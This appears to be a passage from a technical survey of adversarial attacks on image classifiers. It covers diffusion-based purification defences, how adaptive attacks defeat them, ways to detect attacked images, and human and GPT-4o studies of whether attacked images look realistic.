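Much of the remaining accuracy depends on the purifier's random draws. If the attacker knows them in advance, accuracy drops to 16.8%, according to figures Yuezhang and Wei collected. In their own measurements, the random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as small changes to the input did, so a gradient calculated for one set of draws is a poor guide to the next. In Nie and colleagues' first experiments, replacing the random sampler with a deterministic one had already reduced accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%.

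A real defender draws fresh noise that the attacker can't predict, so 16.8% understates the protection in ordinary use. But randomness also helps an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly. An image that the system mislabels in 2% of independent runs has an 87% chance of at least one wrong label in 100 runs. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a purifier's outputs varied so much that they sometimes made the classifier mislabel images it would otherwise get right. In a small test on a nine-step purifier, worst-case accuracy after 100 rounds of attack was 14.1%. The attack processed only 16 images a day on a high-end graphics processor, so the computing time it needs also gives some protection.

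These adaptive attacks all stayed within a pixel limit. DiffBreak (2025) drops that limit and uses smooth perturbations that keep the image close to the original, as measured by LPIPS. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result agrees with the theory, since smooth changes resemble the ordinary variation between photographs and a denoiser tends to keep them. This may also be why TIM survives better than DIM in the table above, because TIM smooths its gradient across neighbouring pixels.

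### Guided purification

Several newer purifiers guide the denoising steps so that the image keeps its content. ScoreAG's purification mode does this by dropping the transformation mode's push toward a wrong label and keeping only the pull toward the input image. Without that pull, the output is unrelated to the input, and the classifier can only guess. As the guidance gets stronger, accuracy under attack levels off at a strength of about 10 and then declines, because the output begins to reproduce the attack. On CIFAR-10, the method kept 93.9% accuracy on clean images and 90.7% under ScoreAG's own attack, both better than DiffPure. Kollovieh and colleagues tested it only against attackers who ignore the purifier, and they call computing gradients through it efficiently an open problem. DiffPure also looked much stronger before anyone attacked it effectively.

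The pull toward the input acts on both the photograph's content and the attacker's changes. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, object to earlier guided purifiers for this reason and warn that guidance can preserve or even strengthen an attack. Using an ordinary classifier as the guide is no safer, because the attack may fool it too. This objection applies to the method in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024), which uses a classifier and skips the initial noise because noise can change what an image shows.

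Lin and colleagues therefore train a separate guide. Its loss rewards correct labels on clean images and penalises any difference between its outputs for a clean image and for an attacked copy:

$$\mathcal L\bigl(f_\phi(x),y\bigr) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal D\bigl(f_\phi(x),\,f_\phi(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

During purification, the guide steers the image so that the guide's outputs stay close to those it gave for the input image. This leaves the diffusion model unchanged and avoids the extra computation of adversarial training through the whole sampler. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods without extra data, on both clean and attacked images. The guide has a predictable weakness against sampling attacks because it learns from bounded noise, like the classifiers that AdvDiff and ScoreAG fool. If an attacked image also fools the guide,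 the guidance will help to keep the wrong label.

*TARO* purifies by optimisation and reports 90.1% accuracy under DiffBreak's smooth attack. Given how far DiffPure's accuracy fell, this figure warrants caution until other researchers have designed attacks specifically for TARO.

### Detecting the images

A defender can also try to reject attacked images instead of repairing them. Networks trained to recognise generated images might catch AdvDiff's output, but they would also reject every harmless generated image, so a service that accepts such images could not use them. Attackers can also target these detectors, as the attack described earlier did by optimising the starting noise.

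Detecting the attack itself is harder, but the success rates above point to some workable checks. One is to compare the classifier's label before and after purification. This would flag at least 58% of AdvDiff's targeted images but far fewer of HAM's or NCF's, and would raise false alarms whenever purification changed the label of an ordinary photograph. Kollovieh and colleagues write that detecting adversarial examples is impossible, and so purify every image, but that claim is too strong as a general rule.

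A second classifier could serve the same purpose. AdvDiff's targeted images transfer poorly, so the two networks would usually give them different labels. The check would miss many of HAM's images, which transfer well.

The defender can best detect an attack when the attacker has tampered with the defender's own generator, because the defender knows what the user asked for and can compare the request with the classifier's label. Every successful attack produces a mismatch, but so does every ordinary classifier error.

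## Whether people find the attacked images realistic

Many papers on unrestricted attacks judge realism with automatic scores alone. The most thorough test with human viewers is SCOOTER (Fazlija et al., 2025). In it, 346 people rated images from six attacks, three of which use a diffusion model. All six attacks made changes that people noticed.

### A definition that people can test

Fazlija and colleagues start from a photograph $x$ that has a single correct label, which the classifier $f$ gets right. An attacker turns it into $x'$ without a limit on how far the pixels may move. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

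1. The label that people most often give $x'$ is the one they most often give $x$.
2. The classifier gives $x'$ a different label.
3. People's average rating of how real the attacked images look differs from their average rating of the originals by at most a tolerance $\Delta$.

The first condition is the requirement that a person still sees the intended class. The third is a weak version of the requirement that the distribution stays the same, because it compares only average ratings. An attack could meet it with a mixture of flawless and badly damaged images if the originals were equally uneven. The third condition therefore describes an attack as a whole and doesn't show whether a particular image looks real.

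The definition requires an original photograph, so it excludes images that AdvDiff generates from noise.

### How the study worked

Fazlija and colleagues recruited between 50 and 74 people for each attack through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers added six images to check whether participants were paying attention.

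The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet pictures. The researchers had removed pictures with visible edits, such as watermarks and filters, and kept only those that the victim classifier labelled correctly. This classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255.

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and NCF recolour separate regions. Three others are diffusion-based. ACA alters the starting noise, DiffAttack alters a late state in the sampling process, and AdvPP alters the state at every step.

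AdvPP is the study's name for the method of Zhang and colleagues. It first fine-tunes a diffusion model on the one photograph under attack, so that the model's samples stay close to it. It then adds noise to the photograph and denoises it with the fine-tuned model, drawing each new state from

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\mu(x_t) - \frac{c}{T}\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} L\bigl(f(\hat x_0), y_a\bigr),\; \Sigma\right),$$

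where $L$ is the classification loss for the wrong label $y_a$, $c$ is the strength and $T$ is the number of steps. This is look-ahead guidance, as in ScoreAG, but the fine-tuned model takes the place of ScoreAG's distance penalty. The need to fine-tune a model for every photograph makes AdvPP slow.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that real and attacked images get the same average rating. A nonsignificant result may mean that the images are equally convincing, or that the study was too small to detect the difference. When there is a difference, recruiting fewer people makes a nonsignificant result more likely, which helps an attacker who wants to report "no significant difference". Suppose a small study measures a gap of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.4. The p-value is about 0.21, which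 isn't significant, but the data are compatible with any gap from about −0.3 to 1.3.

Equivalence testing, unlike an ordinary significance test, assumes that the gap is larger than some margin, here 0.2 points, and checks whether the data rule that out. It uses two one-sided tests, one against a gap below −0.2 and one against a gap above 0.2, and an attack passes only if both are significant. At a significance level of 5%, the measured gap has to lie at least 1.64 standard errors inside both limits. A study with a standard error of 0.4 therefore couldn't show equivalence for any measured gap. If the measured gap were 0.05, the standard error would have to be about 0.09 or less. Fazlija and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences in how suspicious participants are and how odd the pictures look.

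The researchers set the margin by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and recording how the average rating of real photographs varied. In the SemAdv experiment, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92, so a margin of 0.2 covers even extreme chance variation. This method doesn't measure how large a gap would matter to someone glancing at a picture in everyday use.

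### What people noticed

The table gives the results, including a seventh study that the researchers added for GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that works by transfer from other classifiers.

| Attack | Success on the robust ResNet-50 | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
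| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

None of the attacks passed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap is five times the margin of 0.2. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove a difference, but the p-values were all above 0.999, so the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have been significant for every attack.

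Fazlija and colleagues describe different flaws in each method's images. DiffAttack made textures unrealistically smooth and garbled written text. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed backgrounds. ACA produced what they call entirely new images, with the main object drawn abstractly and little detail in the background.

AdvPP and ACA also lowered people's trust in real photographs, which scored 0.59 and 0.72 in those experiments, compared with about 1.0 in the DiffAttack experiment. Participants also spent longer on each image, a little over eight seconds compared with 6.6. People seem to become unsure about all the images, including the real ones, when the attacked images are harder to spot.

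More successful attacks seem to produce less realistic images, although the researchers conclude that success and realism don't correlate. If the seven attacks are ranked by success rate and by how modified their images looked, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.89. Seven attacks is a small sample, and they weren't tuned to equal strength, but the pattern fits the familiar trade-off between success and realism. AdvPP's images looked the most realistic partly because the attack changed them too little to fool the classifier more than 8% of the time.

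Nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed, so the study tests the third condition of the definition but not the first. This matters most for ACA, because an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled only 27% of its successful images correctly, and three other networks labelled 30% to 36% correctly. For AdvPP's images, the four networks' accuracy was 85% to 91%. The low accuracy on ACA's images may be because they transfer well, or because many of them no longer show the original object.

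### How hard the test was

The study made it harder for attacked images to pass as unedited than it would be in ordinary use. Participants knew that some images were edited and were looking for signs of it. They had been told to rate unusually sharp edges as a modification, and AdvPP tends to produce such edges. The photographs also kept their original dimensions, while AdvPP's images were 256 pixels square and DiffAttack worked at 224, so participants may have recognized some attacked images by their lower resolution.

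The low ratings for ACA and DiffAttack may come partly from the diffusion models rather than the attacks. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, encoding and decoding photographs with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone moved them an LPIPS distance of 0.12 from the originals. Ratings of photographs passed through the same diffusion models without an attack would have been a useful control.

The use of a robust classifier probably matters more, since fooling one requires a larger change to the image. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) likewise observes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on robust networks. Fazlija and colleagues chose the robust model to represent a well-defended system, and they note that the example pictures in the colour attacks' original papers look less altered than the ones in their own study.

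They tested only this one victim. To check whether the results depend on it, they measured whether images that fooled more of the four other networks looked more or less real. The correlations were close to zero, between −0.16 and 0.08, which they take as a sign that the findings aren't specific to the victim. But all of these images were made to fool the robust ResNet-50, so the check can't show how real images made against an ordinary classifier would have looked.

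### Smaller studies with ordinary classifiers

Two smaller studies help fill that gap. Zhang and colleagues showed people an original photograph beside its attacked version and gave them ten seconds to pick the modified one. If the two were indistinguishable, people would be wrong half the time. They were wrong 31.2% of the time for AdvPP at its lowest strength and 25.4% at four times that strength. The attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 84.5% of the time at the lower strength and 91.3% at the higher one. Fazlija and colleagues also ran AdvPP at the lowest strength, but it fooled the robust ResNet-50 only 8.1% of the time, so hardening the classifier prevented most of the attack's successes.

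*Latent Transfer Attack* tested DiffAttack with eight participants, who saw one image at a time and answered "original" or "modified". They called DiffAttack's images original 57.0% of the time and clean photographs original 91.5% of the time. The rate for clean photographs is the relevant comparison, rather than the 50% that the paper gives as the chance level. On an equal mixture of attacked images and clean photographs, these viewers would be right about 67% of the time. If these rates hold for more viewers and images, the total variation distance between the attacked images and the clean photographs is at least 0.34, by the guessing-game formula from the second section. The paper calls the study a directional signal because it is so small.

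The same participants judged the paper's own images to be original only 19.0% of the time, about as often as images from one attack that changes pixels directly (19.2%). The paper's attack makes smooth changes, which can survive purification, but people noticed them about as easily as pixel noise.

The AdvDiff paper's user study tested whether generated handwritten digits kept their intended class, not whether they looked natural, and it included no photographs. Dai and colleagues showed 20 people 50 digits from AdvDiff and 50 from a GAN attack, and asked them to mark any that no longer showed the intended digit. Participants marked AdvDiff's digits in 102 of 1,000 judgements and the GAN's in 425 of 1,000. This is good evidence that AdvDiff preserves the class better than the GAN does, but it also means that about a tenth of AdvDiff's images may not be adversarial examples. If the same share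 of its successful attacks have this problem, its success rate on digits falls from 94.2% to about 85%.

Zhang and colleagues used a better design for their own digits. They adjusted every attack until about 90% of its images kept their original class, had five annotators check this, and only then compared success rates. This order prevents an attack from raising its success rate by changing the digit itself. Against a robust network, PGD succeeded 25.3% of the time and their method 100%, though the 100% is inflated because they had discarded the failures by rejection sampling.

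| Measured by | Attack | Victim | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | AdvDiff, digits | ordinary | 20 | 10% marked as flipped labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | AdvPP, lowest strength | ordinary | not reported | wrong choice in 31% of pairs |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | DiffAttack | ordinary | 8 | 57% called original, against 91.5% of clean photographs |
| Fazlija and colleagues | AdvPP | robust | 50 | −0.52, against 0.59 for real images |
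| Fazlija and colleagues | DiffAttack | robust | 50 | −1.39, against 1.00 for real images |

Images from both diffusion attacks on ordinary classifiers came much closer to passing for real than the SCOOTER ratings suggest, but people could still tell them from real images more often than not.

### How the automatic scores fared

Fazlija and colleagues also computed eight automatic scores for the six main attacks and combined them into one ranking. NCF, whose images people found the least convincing, came first. AdvPP, whose images people found the most convincing, came fifth, and ACA came last.

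The table shows three of the scores. The Fréchet distance is calculated like FID but with features from DINOv2, a more recent network, and the kernel distance corresponds to KID. Lower is better for both. TOPIQ compares each attacked image with its original, and higher is better. The image counts follow from the success rates.

| Attack, from most to least convincing | Images | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | TOPIQ |
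|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 |
| SemAdv | 422 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 |
| NCF | 2,736 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people. Much of this reversal may come from the number of images, since small sets tend to score worse. AdvPP had 241 successes to compare with 2,966 photographs, while NCF had more than ten times as many successes. A small set also covers fewer kinds of object, so it differs from the full set even if every image is perfect. The usual estimate of the kernel distance is not biased by small samples, and it ranks AdvPP and SemAdv as the best two, as people do. But it still ranks NCF, with its garish colours, ahead of ACA and DiffAttack.

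Scores for single images don't have the problem of set size. The researchers compared 15 such scores, including LPIPS and structural similarity, with the average human rating of each attacked image. TOPIQ did best overall, but its correlation with the human ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.15 for the other four attacks. Noise in the ratings explains some of this. The 50 participants rated 50 attacked images each, so a typical DiffAttack image received only about two ratings, and no score could predict such an average well. But AdvPP's images received about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation for them was still only 0.10.

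The study didn't compute FID, so it is indirect evidence about papers that rely on FID. DiffAttack provides a more direct comparison. In the HAM paper's tests on an ordinary classifier, DiffAttack's FID was only about five points above that of clean photographs, and HAM's was one point lower than DiffAttack's. Yet the eight viewers in *Latent Transfer Attack* called DiffAttack's images modified 43% of the time and clean photographs 8.5% of the time. Images can therefore have an FID close to that of clean photographs and still contain changes that people often notice, so HAM's one-point lead over DiffAttack is not evidence that people would find its images realistic. The same is true of the one-point differences in the DPAC paper, although FID can still reveal a collapse like that of DPAC's baseline at high strength.

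### A language model as a rater

A full SCOOTER study costs about $293 per attack, so the researchers also tried having GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, rate the images, with instructions based on those for people. Rating an entire set of 2,966 images cost under $5.

GPT-4o gave real photographs an average rating of 1.81, DiffAttack's images −1.51, ACA's −0.63 and AdvPP's 0.50. It rated 89% of DiffAttack's images negatively but only 29% of AdvPP's, so it missed most of the edits in the most convincing set. Its averages are still useful. Although GPT-4o rated real photographs much higher than people did, the gap between its averages for real photographs and AdvPP's images was 1.31 points, close to the human gap of 1.11. Its ranking of the six attacks also matched people's ranking better than the combined automatic scores did.

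These results are from 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. A newer model might detect AdvPP's edits more reliably than people do, which would make it a stricter test of realism but a worse substitute for human viewers.

### The attacks that remain untested

AdvPP is the only per-step attack in the SCOOTER study. The study did not include HAM or DPAC, nor did it include AdvDiff, AdvDiffuser, ScoreAdv, Diff-PGD or NatADiff, which the survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed describes among the attacks that guide the sampler. Collins and colleagues use FID to support the claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors.

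AdvPP's result doesn't carry over to AdvDiff, which guides the sampler differently and doesn't keep its images close to a photograph. Against an ordinary classifier, AdvDiff changes its images so little that people may well be unable to tell them from images generated without the attack. To test this directly, researchers could generate pairs of images from the same starting noise, with and without the attack, and ask one group of people whether each image looks modified and another group what it shows.
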